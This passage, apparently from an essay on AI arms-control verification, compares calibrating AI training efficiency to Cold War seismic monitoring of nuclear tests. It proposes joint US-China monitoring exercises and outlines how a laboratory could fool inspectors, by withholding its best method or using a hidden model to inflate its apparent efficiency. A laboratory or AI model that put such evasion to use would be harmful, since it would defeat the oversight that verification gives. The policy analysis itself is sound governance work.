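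The rock under Semipalatinsk did not change between 1974 and 1988, so scientists could use one well-measured nuclear explosion to reassess many earlier ones. A laboratory's efficiency changes too quickly for that. If it grows between threefold and tenfold a year, a measurement is off by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2 for a run six months earlier or later. Efficiency also differs between laboratories, so a run observed at DeepSeek would reveal little about Moonshot or OpenAI.

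A laboratory can also manipulate the quantity that inspectors are trying to measure, whereas the Soviet Union could not change the rock between its test site and a seismic station in Norway. The laboratory could hold back its best method to keep it secret, or use data from a hidden model to appear more efficient than it is. An inflated calibration would give it an excuse for future violations.

Frequent observed runs would help, especially if they began before anyone made an accusation. Daley points to a group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions. Those methods later became part of the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He wants the United States and China to test AI monitoring together in short cycles, and thinks they could begin with unofficial exercises. Cycles for calibrating training efficiency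 would have to last months at most, because a calibration that took even two years could be wrong by a factor of 9 to 100 by the time anyone used it.
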